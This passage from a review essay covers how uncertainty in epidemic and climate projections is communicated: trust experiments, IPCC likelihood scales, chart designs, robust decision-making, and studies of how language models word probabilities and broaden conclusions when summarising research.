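*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 per cent of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

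Their second study is closer to the subject of simulations because half of its 2,309 British participants read a projection of about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day over the coming week. One group also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or the source, but it also did not make the projection seem more uncertain, even though its top was almost three times its bottom. Average perceived uncertainty was 3.94 with the range and 3.99 without it, but 4.44 with the caveat. An assistant could give a range and add a caveat to make the uncertainty more noticeable, provided that the caveat says something specific.

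Some studies have found that showing uncertainty reduces trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026), which used fuzzy symbols to show uncertainty, found that low uncertainty may not erode trust but high uncertainty significantly reduced it. Perhaps people can judge the fuzziness of a symbol more easily than the width of an unfamiliar numerical range.

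The broadest evidence on trust in the source comes from *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which combined 28 studies and found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust. Individually, 23 of the studies had null results. The seven studies without major methodological flaws also showed no overall effect.

Readers can react to stated uncertainty in opposite ways even when the average effect is near zero. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that stating uncertainty reduced trust more when the evidence agreed with what readers already believed. Van der Bles and colleagues, by contrast, found that attitudes towards immigration did not change how people responded to uncertainty about migration figures. *What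 Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* describes a study in which discussing uncertainty made the source seem more honest to 66 per cent of participants, but not to the rest.

Most of these experiments measure trust before readers could find out whether the number was right. For long-range projections, trust after a revision matters more, because modellers will almost certainly revise the figures several times. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious health authority's statement that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation. When the finding later changed, trust fell less if the authority had stated its uncertainty at the start. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial about vaccines, similarly found that unwarranted certainty could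 help at first but do damage later. That trial combined a range with an explanation of the uncertainty, so it can't show which helped.

These results are a good reason to state uncertainty even if it reduces trust somewhat on the first reading. Someone who read in 2014 that there would be 10.9 billion people in 2100, with no range, might well lose confidence in the UN on seeing the projection lowered to 10.2 billion a decade later.

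### Probability words

Modellers who don't want to give a number often write "likely" or "very unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives such words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, and "very unlikely" means at most 10 per cent.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Readers typically took "very likely" to mean well under 90 per cent and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10, so their estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. This happened even when they had access to the IPCC's definitions. Printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart. A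 later study by the same group found this pattern in 24 countries.

Suppose a hospital will cancel routine operations if the chance of running out of beds exceeds 20 per cent. An assistant writes that a shortage is "very unlikely", meaning less than 10 per cent, but the manager takes this to mean 25 per cent and cancels the operations. If the assistant had written "very unlikely (less than 10 per cent)", the manager could have seen that the chance was below 20 per cent.

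Van der Bles and colleagues also note that many studies have found considerable variation in what readers take the words to mean, so choosing a better word cannot fix the problem for everyone. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review for health communicators, reports that people sometimes view advisers who use "probably" more negatively. It also reports that people may prefer a narrow numerical range to a wide one, which would reward advisers for false precision.

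Adding a number helps only if evidence supports it. If the question is, for example, whether a new variant will escape the vaccine next winter, "unlikely (10 to 33 per cent)" is clearer than "unlikely", but readers may also think the range was calculated when nobody could have calculated it.

### Decisions with and without probabilities

In 2012, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested how stated uncertainty affects decisions. Participants played managers of a road maintenance company who had to decide whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if ice formed. Some saw only a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing.

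People who had the probability made better decisions, salting more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not. They also trusted the forecast more. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people who had only the temperature became reluctant to act, but the probability reduced this effect. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions on its own, but participants who had both the advice and the probability did best.

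*From Delays to Densities* (2024) used a similar salting task to compare speech, text and charts. Vaguer forecasts led to more conservative decisions in all three formats. In the text versions, people trusted the most concrete forecast most, and putting hedge words in italics reduced trust. Whether a more conservative decision is better depends on the consequences of acting and of not acting.

Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, used a task where the best decision is easy to calculate. Participants decided whether to switch off a power line that could start a wildfire if the wind exceeded 50 miles an hour. A correct decision earned 5 cents, and switching off always cost 2 cents. Leaving the line on when the wind exceeded the limit cost 10 cents. If p is the probability of exceeding the limit, the expected payoffs in cents are:

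- Switch off: 5p − 2
- Leave on: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

The two are equal when p = 0.35, so participants should have switched off the line whenever the probability was above 35 per cent.

Many people appear to use a simpler rule and act if the interval on the chart crosses the danger line, so the level of the interval determines how cautious they are. A 50 per cent interval leaves a 25 per cent chance above its upper end, so the rule triggers a switch-off whenever the chance of crossing the line exceeds 25 per cent, which is fairly close to the best threshold. With a 95 per cent interval, that chance need only exceed 2.5 per cent, which leads to far too many switch-offs. Fygenson and colleagues report that earlier experiments with this task found more risk-averse decisions with 95 per cent intervals.

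If an assistant knows that a region has 2,000 hospital beds, it should report the chance that the region will need more, provided it can defend that probability. Officials then do not have to work out the chance from a 95 per cent interval, which may not be the most helpful thing to show even if its coverage is perfect.

### One interval or many curves

Charts of COVID-19 forecasts usually showed either one central line with a shaded interval or a separate curve for each model. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) compared these designs in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, using forecasts of US deaths from November 2021. Participants rated their trust in each chart from 0 to 100 and predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks.

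In the first experiment, with 200 people, the 95 per cent interval was the most trusted chart, scoring 18 to 36 points higher than the charts with several curves. Trust in those charts generally rose as the researchers added curves, but levelled off at six to nine. People predicted the trend less accurately with the interval. In the second experiment, with 299 people, the researchers coded answers from −1 for a fall in deaths to 1 for a rise. Deaths fell by 32 per cent. The average answer was 0.4 to 0.9 points closer to the correct one when people saw two or more curves than when they saw the interval.

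This evidence about accuracy is weaker than it looks because all the charts showed forecasts for the same two weeks, so there was only one outcome to predict. If deaths had risen instead, the interval chart would have done best. The evidence on trust is stronger. In a third experiment, researchers showed 800 people the same interval but labelled it as 25, 50, 95 or 99 per cent. Worryingly, trust stayed high even with the 25 and 50 per cent labels, and did not fall in proportion to the stated probability. Many readers probably judged the chart by its appearance.

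*Striking a Balance* (2024) tested eight chart designs on COVID-19 death forecasts from five different dates, with 695 people in one experiment and 389 in another. Participants clicked on the chart to predict the number of deaths four weeks ahead and the range of possible outcomes. The best design grouped the models by their final predictions and showed one curve from each of eight groups. Compared with showing every curve, it reduced the average error by about 16 per cent in the first experiment and 11 per cent in the second, although the second result was only just significant. Participants who saw this design were also less surprised by the actual outcome.

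No design was best on every measure. With an interval chart, participants made about the same average error as with a chart showing every curve, but the odds that their own ranges contained the outcome were about 45 per cent lower. A chart that joined clusters of forecasts into a network of possible paths improved these ranges, mainly by making people choose wider ones. Participants also rated it less accurate and less trustworthy than the chart showing every curve.

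Charts can also change how threatened people feel. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, asked 1,200 Californians to rate their risk before and after seeing one of 16 charts of the same deaths. Charts with all the available models raised the average rating by 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, while charts with a 50 per cent interval lowered it by 0.03 points. Charts of cumulative deaths, which can never go down, raised ratings more than charts of weekly deaths. These changes are small, and the experiment cannot show which rating was closest to the real risk.

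Readers shown several curves may not treat them as separate hypotheses. In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (2026), Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues showed people two or four competing forecasts in two experiments with 500 participants each. Many tried to average the forecasts by eye, while others picked one and ignored the rest. Averaging can produce a value that no model supports, and picking one forecast hides the disagreement. An assistant that shows several curves should therefore state in words whether a value in between is plausible. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how charts with multiple forecasts shape readers' impressions of the underlying distribution.

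### Expert disagreement and deep uncertainty

Readers seem to lose more trust when they are told that experts disagree than when they are given a numerical range. Gustafson and Rice, in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 48 experiments and found that most of the negative effects came from studies that presented uncertainty as disagreement among scientists. Presenting it this way never had positive effects. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found a weaker pattern, in which expert disagreement slightly worsened attitudes, by 0.12 standard deviations, but did not affect credibility.

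Readers' trust may depend on how a writer describes disagreement among experts. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which a source was less credible when half the experts asserted a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the link was uncertain. It also describes an experiment with the opposite tendency, in which people trusted the medical profession more when unaffiliated researchers raised the uncertainty than when the scientists behind the study did.

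An assistant should not invent a consensus to protect its credibility, but it can often report a point of agreement along with the dispute. For example, the main population projections all show a peak before 2100. Including this is more accurate than saying only that "experts disagree about the population in 2100", and may damage trust less.

The usual advice from this research is to give a range instead of a vague caveat, but under deep uncertainty there may be no defensible range. Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, reviewed 413 experiments and found that researchers usually treat uncertainty only as probability. The experiments that come closest to testing deep uncertainty add a label for the quality of the evidence or the forecaster's confidence.

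In the first power-line experiment, with 296 people, some charts had a caption stating that the forecasters had low or high confidence. The high-confidence caption made little difference. With the low-confidence caption, people switched off the line more often when the charted probability was 25 per cent, but less often when it was 50 or 75 per cent. The caption seems to have made people less sure what to do rather than more cautious, since caution would have produced more switch-offs at every level. The outcomes matched the charted probabilities regardless of the caption, so changing decisions because of it would have cost participants money on average. Outside the laboratory, a justified warning about a model should change some decisions, but the experiment could not test whether people changed the right ones.

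A second experiment, with 314 people, added a medium confidence level. Its effect was inconsistent, and at low levels of risk it rarely differed from the effect of high confidence. Many readers may therefore respond to a three-level confidence scale as if it had only two levels.

*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) found a similar asymmetry in three experiments with 6,489 people. Labels stating that the evidence was of low or uncertain quality reduced people's trust in the information and their use of it in decisions, while a high-quality label had about the same effect as no label. Readers evidently treat an unlabelled result much like a well-supported one, so an assistant that omits the warning on a weak projection in effect presents it as strong.

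Explaining the label did not change its effects in those experiments. But some caveats reduce trust less than others. Kerr and colleagues cite a study of UK economic growth in which a warning that the figure would probably change as new information arrived had no effect on trust in the source. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a Canadian experiment in which experts disagreed about a fictitious micro-organism in tap water. People trusted the government slightly more when it called the organism a potential risk and recommended precautions. Officials sometimes have to give such advice without numbers. As Hurricane Harvey flooded Texas in 2017, the US National Weather Service tweeted that "all impacts are unknown & beyond anything experienced", according to the National Academy of Sciences.

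All these results should be applied to long-range simulations with some caution. The wind forecasts covered one hour and the COVID-19 charts two to four weeks, so readers could reasonably expect the models to be roughly right. Most participants were members of the public, who may respond differently from an official who is responsible for the outcome. Dries and colleagues add that most studies of trust used fictitious situations with no real communicator. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, the source was an official report or a group of civil servants or statisticians. A reader who already doubts that an AI science assistant can model an epidemic might react differently to its caveats.

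## Formats for reporting when no single probability can be defended

Climate scientists, policy analysts, a philosopher and a group of AI researchers have each proposed what an adviser should report when the evidence supports no single range or probability. Because the proposals come from different fields, they are easier to compare when applied to one case.

In an invented case, a regional health official asks an AI science assistant on 1 September how many people with a respiratory virus the hospitals will admit in the worst week of the coming winter. The hospitals can take 600 a week without cancelling planned operations. The assistant runs one scenario in which a variant that escapes existing immunity arrives in the autumn and one in which no such variant does. It also uses two model structures, because nobody knows whether people's protection against severe disease will last through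 the winter or fade by December.

| Scenario | Protection in the model | Median peak week | 95 per cent range | Runs above 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variant | lasts | 300 | 200 to 450 | under 1% |
| No variant | fades | 500 | 350 to 700 | 15% |
| Variant | lasts | 700 | 450 to 1,050 | 76% |
| Variant | fades | 1,400 | 900 to 2,200 | over 99% |

The last column gives shares of simulation runs. To turn them into one probability of a shortage, the assistant would need a probability that the variant arrives and another that protection fades, and it has good evidence for neither.

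### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's probability words, such as "very likely", belong to one of two scales that its authors use. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define the likelihood scale as follows:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
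| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

The second scale, confidence, has five levels from "very low" to "very high" and rates how well founded a finding is. Authors judge the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and then the agreement (low, medium or high). Stronger evidence or agreement generally raises confidence, but no fixed formula combines them, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability.

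How precise a statement should be depends on how much the authors know. The guidance has six levels:

1. They hardly understand what determines the outcome. They give no confidence level, only a description of the evidence and agreement, and explain the main factors.
2. They know the direction of a change but not its size.
3. They know its order of magnitude.
4. They can give a range, with a probability if possible and otherwise only a level of confidence.
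5. They can give a probability for an event or a range.
6. They can give a full probability distribution.

At the last two levels, confidence should be high or very high.

In the invented case, the assistant would stop at different levels for different questions. In both models a variant raises admissions, so the assistant can at least state the direction of the effect. It can also give a range for the size of the peak if a variant arrives. On whether one will arrive, it may not get past the first level. "About as likely as not" would be wrong, because the guidance forbids using that term to express a lack of knowledge. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest judging a cause and its effect separately. This suits scenario projections well, because an assistant could express high confidence that a variant would raise admissions and no confidence about whether one will arrive.

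The scales are harder to use than they look. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts contributing to the IPCC's sixth assessment. It asked them to give the range of probabilities that phrases such as "likely" with "high confidence" conveyed, and counted an answer as correct if it fell within the official range.

| Phrase | Correct with high confidence | Correct with medium confidence |
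|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

This test is strict because it counts an answer of 60 to 80 per cent for "likely" as wrong. But the official range is the same at both confidence levels, so strictness alone doesn't explain the large drop between the columns. When confidence was medium, the experts gave answers closer to 50 per cent, treating weaker evidence as a less extreme probability. Kause and colleagues also cite interviews in which some IPCC authors called the confidence and likelihood scales interchangeable, while others took confidence as a judgement about the quality of a likelihood estimate.

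If the people who write the reports disagree about this, other readers are unlikely to do better. Likelihood words cause confusion even on their own. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* describes an experiment in which people saw a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose an "unlikely" amount. Most picked a value outside the models' range, although the IPCC uses "unlikely" for chances as high as one in three.

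The philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have proposed a way to connect the scales. Report authors would sort the possible probability distributions into tiers of plausibility. A statement based only on the top tier would be precise but carry modest confidence. Adding lower tiers would widen the range and raise the confidence. For example, the chance of more than 600 admissions if a variant arrives is 76 per cent in one model and nearly 100 per cent in the other. Adding a less plausible model that gives 40 per cent would widen the range to between 40 and nearly 100 per cent, which the assistant could report with more confidence.

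*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that climate scientists lack such a collection of distributions for most quantities and have no principled way to rank the ones they have. An AI science assistant could probably solve the first problem by building many models. Ranking them would still require judgement, so the assistant would have to explain why it put a model in the second tier rather than the first.

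### Reporting a judgement as well as the model's output

Nguyen, whose criticism of Report 9 came up earlier, thinks modellers should give officials that kind of judgement. His slogan is "tell me what you think (and why), not (just) what your models say". Warning officials that a model is only a model does not do this, because they already know it and still cannot tell in which direction the model is likely to be wrong, or by how much.

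Nguyen takes an example from the IPCC's fifth assessment. Under the highest emissions pathway, 90 per cent of the climate models' results for warming by the end of the century fell between 2.6 and 4.8 °C. Because the models share simplifications and biases, the IPCC reported that range as only "likely", which means a probability of at least 66 per cent. Report 9's modellers could also have lowered the probability attached to their range, or widened the range and kept the probability.

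The obvious objection is that this makes the advice subjective. Anybody with the code can rerun a model and get the same output. If an epidemiologist decides that a range for hospital beds with a 95 per cent probability in the model deserves only 80 per cent in reality, a colleague may not be able to reproduce that decision. Nguyen has several replies:

- Modellers have already used their judgement, and perhaps their values, in building the model, so its raw output is not free of either.
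- Being able to repeat a calculation does not make it accurate. An expert who knows what a model omits should be able to get closer to the truth.
- If modellers publish each adjustment with its reason, others can check whether their values influenced it.
- A group with varied values that agrees on an adjustment after discussion is less likely to reflect one person's bias.

He also considers a statistical alternative, in which the analyst treats the true value as the model's output plus an error and estimates that error from how far off the model's past predictions were. This method needs observations that did not exist in mid-March 2020, and the analyst still has to choose starting assumptions.

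The second reply is the most important. It is also the least tested, because Nguyen does not compare the accuracy of adjusted and unadjusted projections. The argument from group agreement is also weaker than it sounds. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion.

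Nguyen has in mind modellers who know their model's weaknesses from long use. An AI science assistant that has just written a model has no such experience with it, so its "80 per cent" might have no basis. It should therefore base any adjustment on a record, such as the low coverage of individual models in the US Scenario Modeling Hub's evaluation. That record doesn't justify a particular probability for a new model's range, but it does give a reason that others can check for putting the probability well below 95 per cent.

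### Robust decision-making: reporting when a plan fails

Nguyen's approach still ends in a projection. Robust decision-making instead tests the official's possible plans in many futures and reports what makes each plan fail. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* divides the method into a cycle of four steps, which the invented region can illustrate.

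The official and the assistant first structure the decision by listing the possible plans, the uncertain factors and the measure of success. Suppose the official can choose to add no places, to open 900 extra places a week now for £9 million, or to spend £1 million on preparations and open the places only if admissions pass a trigger level in November. Each admission above capacity in the peak week costs £20,000 in cancelled operations and transfers.

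The second step is to run every plan in every future. A real study would use thousands of futures, but the four median peaks are enough to show the method. The table gives the total cost in millions of pounds.

| Plan | No variant, protection lasts | No variant, protection fades | Variant, protection lasts | Variant, protection fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra places | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Open places now | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
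| Prepare, open on trigger | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

In this example, admissions reach the trigger only in the last future, where the plan also loses £2 million before the new places open.

The third step is to find out what the failures have in common. One way to define failure is by regret, the difference between a plan's cost and that of the best plan for the same future. If the official counts a regret of more than £5 million as a failure, adding no places fails only when a variant arrives and protection also fades, where its regret is £7 million. Opening places now has regrets of £7 million to £9 million in the other three futures, so it fails in all of them. Preparing never fails, because its regret is at most £3 million. When there are thousands of futures, software searches for the combinations of conditions that best separate failures from successes.

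The fourth step is to compare the trade-offs, and then the cycle starts again with better plans or harder tests. The assistant should look for a future in which the plan to prepare fails. If admissions rise so fast that the new places open after the peak, the plan costs 1 + 9 + 16 = £26 million, which is worse than doing nothing. The official therefore needs to know how quickly the hospitals can open a ward, and no forecast of admissions would have shown that this matters. The assistant should also test the top of the range, 2,200 admissions, where opening 900 more places would still leave only 1,500 available.

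This format is useful for an official with a specific choice to make, but less so for a journalist or researcher who wants to know how bad the winter will be and has no plans to compare. The results also depend heavily on the measure of success, and the official may not be the right person to choose it alone.

### Letting professions shape the wording

The invented official counts a cancelled operation only as a cost. A surgeon or a patient waiting for a new hip might consider 100 cancellations a failure however little they cost, and no simulation can determine who is right. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty, where people can legitimately interpret a situation in more than one way, from gaps in knowledge, which more information could in principle fill.

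Delacroix and colleagues' main example is a doctor whose patient keeps returning with vague, changing complaints that might be signs of domestic abuse. An AI system could give probabilities for various illnesses, but it could not settle what the doctor should write in the record or whether asking directly would put the patient at risk. A percentage might distract from both questions. They suggest that the system instead point out that the pattern of visits deserves attention and that taking more time to hear the patient's account might help.

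They want a team of doctors, ethicists and patient advocates to help developers write such messages, a process they call participatory refinement. The team would agree when the system should raise a concern and in what words, then revise both in the light of experience. This differs from a settings menu because the profession decides together and may create new categories of uncertainty. For winter admissions, hospital managers, clinicians and patients could decide what counts as a shortage and which omissions a summary must always mention.

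No trial has tested the proposal. Delacroix and colleagues take their examples from medicine and teaching, not from simulations, and they admit that collective deliberation takes time that organisations usually adopt AI to save. A profession might also settle on wording that does more to protect its members than to inform readers.

The IPCC is a large scientific community that agreed on its own vocabulary, but the survey by Kause and colleagues shows that this did not produce a shared understanding. The vocabulary also suited some disciplines better than others. 81 per cent of physical scientists said they used the guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of social scientists and engineers. One respondent complained of having to force findings about human choices and values into the confidence scale. This supports the idea that different professions need different wording,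 but it also suggests that any group that agrees on wording should test whether its own members, and then its readers, understand it the same way.

### Should an adviser always give a probability?

These proposals reflect a dispute about whether an adviser may decline to give a probability at all. Those who think an adviser may not decline argue that the official will act on a probability anyway. In the invented region, preparing costs £1 million more than adding no places in three of the futures and £4 million less in the fourth, which combines a variant with fading protection. Preparing is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of the fourth future exceeds 20 per cent. An official who wants the lowest average cost and adds no places is acting as if that chance were below 20 per cent, even if nobody has said so. An assistant that withholds its estimate leaves this judgement to somebody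 who probably knows less about variants. Others can also criticise a stated probability and, over enough cases, score its accuracy.

The other side can reply that we can infer very little from the official's choice. Preparing costs least on average of the three plans for any probability from 20 per cent to at least 67 per cent, so the official needs to know only that the probability is somewhere in that range. Some officials also care more about avoiding the worst case than about the average cost, and we cannot infer a probability from their choice. Even when we can infer a probability from someone's choice, the choice is not evidence that the probability is right.

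The argument against reporting unsupported numbers is that they get separated from the assumptions behind them. Suppose the assistant averages its four medians and reports a peak of 725 admissions. That average gives the variant a 50 per cent chance, which nobody has defended. With a 10 per cent chance, the same calculation gives 465, and the apparent shortage disappears. A reader who sees only "725" cannot know that it came from a default setting. Even if the assistant states the 50 per cent assumption and its weaknesses, anyone who uses the number in another calculation is likely to drop the caveats.

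Defenders of probabilities answer that this is a reason to show the weights rather than avoid them. They can add that the alternatives also contain hidden weights. An analyst who leaves a future out of a robust decision-making study has in effect given it no weight. One who adds an extreme future, such as 5,000 admissions, may change which plan has the smallest regret without saying how likely that future is. The IPCC's guidance supports both positions. In it, Mastrandrea and colleagues write that sound decisions depend on the possible consequences and their probabilities, but they tell authors not to give a probability when the evidence is too poor.

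A rough probability helps when a decision depends on it and the reader can see where it came from, but it does harm when software mixes it into a projection. An AI science assistant should therefore keep poorly supported probabilities out of its calculated ranges. It should first report the probability at which the best plan changes. If every plausible probability is on the same side of that threshold, the decision-maker does not need a better estimate. Otherwise, the assistant should give a range, label it as a judgement, and explain its basis.

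There is often some basis for a rough probability. For example, a change of dominant variant disrupted 7 of the 14 rounds in the Scenario Modeling Hub's evaluation. That frequency is a poor guide to one particular winter, because the rounds overlapped and lasted for different periods, and not every new variant escapes immunity. But it would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the chance of such a disruption is 1 per cent.

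### The same result written two ways

As a point estimate, the assistant's answer to the official would be:

> Hospitals in the region will admit 725 patients in the peak week of this winter.

The layered version uses the same four sets of runs:

> The region's 600 places a week will probably be enough if no variant that escapes immunity arrives this autumn, and probably too few if one does. There is not enough evidence to give a precise probability that one will arrive. The models give 200 to 700 admissions in the peak week without such a variant and 450 to 2,200 with one, but long-range epidemic models have often given ranges that were much too narrow, so admissions could fall outside these. If a variant arrives, one model gives a peak of about 700 because it assumes that protection against severe disease lasts through the winter. The other gives about 1,400 because it assumes that protection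 fades by December. Protection could also fade partly, so values in between are possible. Both models assume that people mix as they did last winter, and neither includes staff sickness or a severe influenza season, either of which could leave fewer than 600 places. A fast-growing new variant, or a rise in severe cases among people vaccinated in the spring, would make a shortage more likely. Preparing extra places now costs less on average than doing nothing if the chance of a variant together with fading protection is above 20 per cent. These results are suitable for decisions made before the end of October, after which the models should be rerun with the latest admissions. A short-range forecast should be used for staffing in the next few weeks, and these results should not be used for the spring.

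The layered version is much longer, and a busy official may read only the beginning, so the condition about the variant is in the first sentence and not in a list of caveats at the end. The point about model ranges being too narrow is next to the ranges for the same reason.

The assistant can copy the ranges from the models' output, but to explain the disagreement it has to find the assumption responsible, ideally by changing one assumption at a time and rerunning the models. The list of omissions is the hardest to check because an assistant can easily list many things that no model includes. It should name only those that could plausibly change the decision. Staff sickness belongs on the list because losing 100 places to it would leave room for only 500 admissions, which is one model's median peak even without a variant.

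## How language models word uncertainty and drop caveats

An AI science assistant uses a language model, the kind of text-producing AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write its reports. Even when the simulation is right, the language model can misreport it by choosing a word that readers take to mean a different probability, or by cutting the conditions attached to a result when it shortens a technical report.

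### From numbers to words

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that people and language models assign to 17 phrases such as "likely" and "little chance". The human estimates came from an earlier survey of 123 people. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2, and ERNIE-4, which was trained mainly on Chinese text. The researchers gave each model short statements such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked how probable the event was.

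GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's for 12 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-3.5's for 11. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 percentage points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely" and "little chance". The medians were the same for "about even", "highly likely" and "almost certain". *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, the university's news article by Ballon, reports that the later journal version found significant differences for 13 phrases.

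Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80 per cent when a reader assumes about 65. GPT-4's median for "highly likely" also changed by 10 points between English and Chinese prompts, so an assistant that briefs officials in both languages could give them different impressions of the same result.

The statements may have affected the answers, because a model might already rate a museum as likely to be crowded at weekends. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) avoided this problem by giving 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the words alone. It compared their answers for 11 expressions with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but generally gave them higher probabilities. The largest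 gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51 per cent and people at about 37. People's average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 per cent, while the models' add up to about 96.

Misreading a word like "unlikely" can change a decision. In the invented region, officials would prepare extra hospital places if the chance of a variant together with fading protection reached 20 per cent. Suppose the assistant had good evidence for a 25 per cent chance and called it "unlikely". An official who took that to mean 15 per cent would not prepare. Readers of IPCC reports made the opposite mistake with "very unlikely", taking it to mean a higher chance than intended, so no single correction would work. Printing the number beside the word deals with both mistakes.

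An assistant also has to turn numbers into words. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what number the word meant. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 points and GPT-5.4 nano by 27, which is worse than the 25 points a model would get by always answering "50". Even an error of five points, close to the best result, can make a 1 per cent risk look like 6 per cent, though it hardly matters at 50 per cent.

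In a test even closer to an assistant's work, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements and asked it to choose the phrase that best described how likely the next one was to fall in a certain range. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures of consistency, but far from perfectly on most. It scored highly on one measure only because it often kept the same phrase when the probability rose. Asking it to reason step by step improved its score on only one of the four.

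*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models do not apply their own hedging words consistently across tasks. If a developer measured what probability "likely" corresponds to for each model and published a conversion table, the table would therefore not work reliably.

### What summaries leave out

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted three ways of making a conclusion broader:

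- dropping the limits on who or what it covers, so that a result about certain patients becomes one about patients in general;
- changing the past tense to the present;
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

In one case, a trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group and left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

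The table shows what percentage of the summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one such broad conclusion. Only 20 per cent of the abstracts themselves did. For the last column, the researchers told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. Blank cells are combinations they did not test.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
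| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of one. For the full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in summaries that experts had written for other doctors.

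Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, so these percentages are not error rates. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" may be harmless if the evidence is strong. In a report on a simulation, however, a small change of verb can be serious because it can turn a scenario projection, such as "Admissions would peak at 1,400 if a variant arrived and protection faded", into a forecast, such as "Admissions will peak at 1,400". The study did not include simulation reports, but the CDC's Ebola figures and Report 9 show how easily human writers and readers drop such conditions.

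One possible cause is that models overrate how convincing sweeping statements are. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, found that models rated scientific conclusions and unquantified general claims more highly than laypeople and experts did.

### Changes in certainty in newer models

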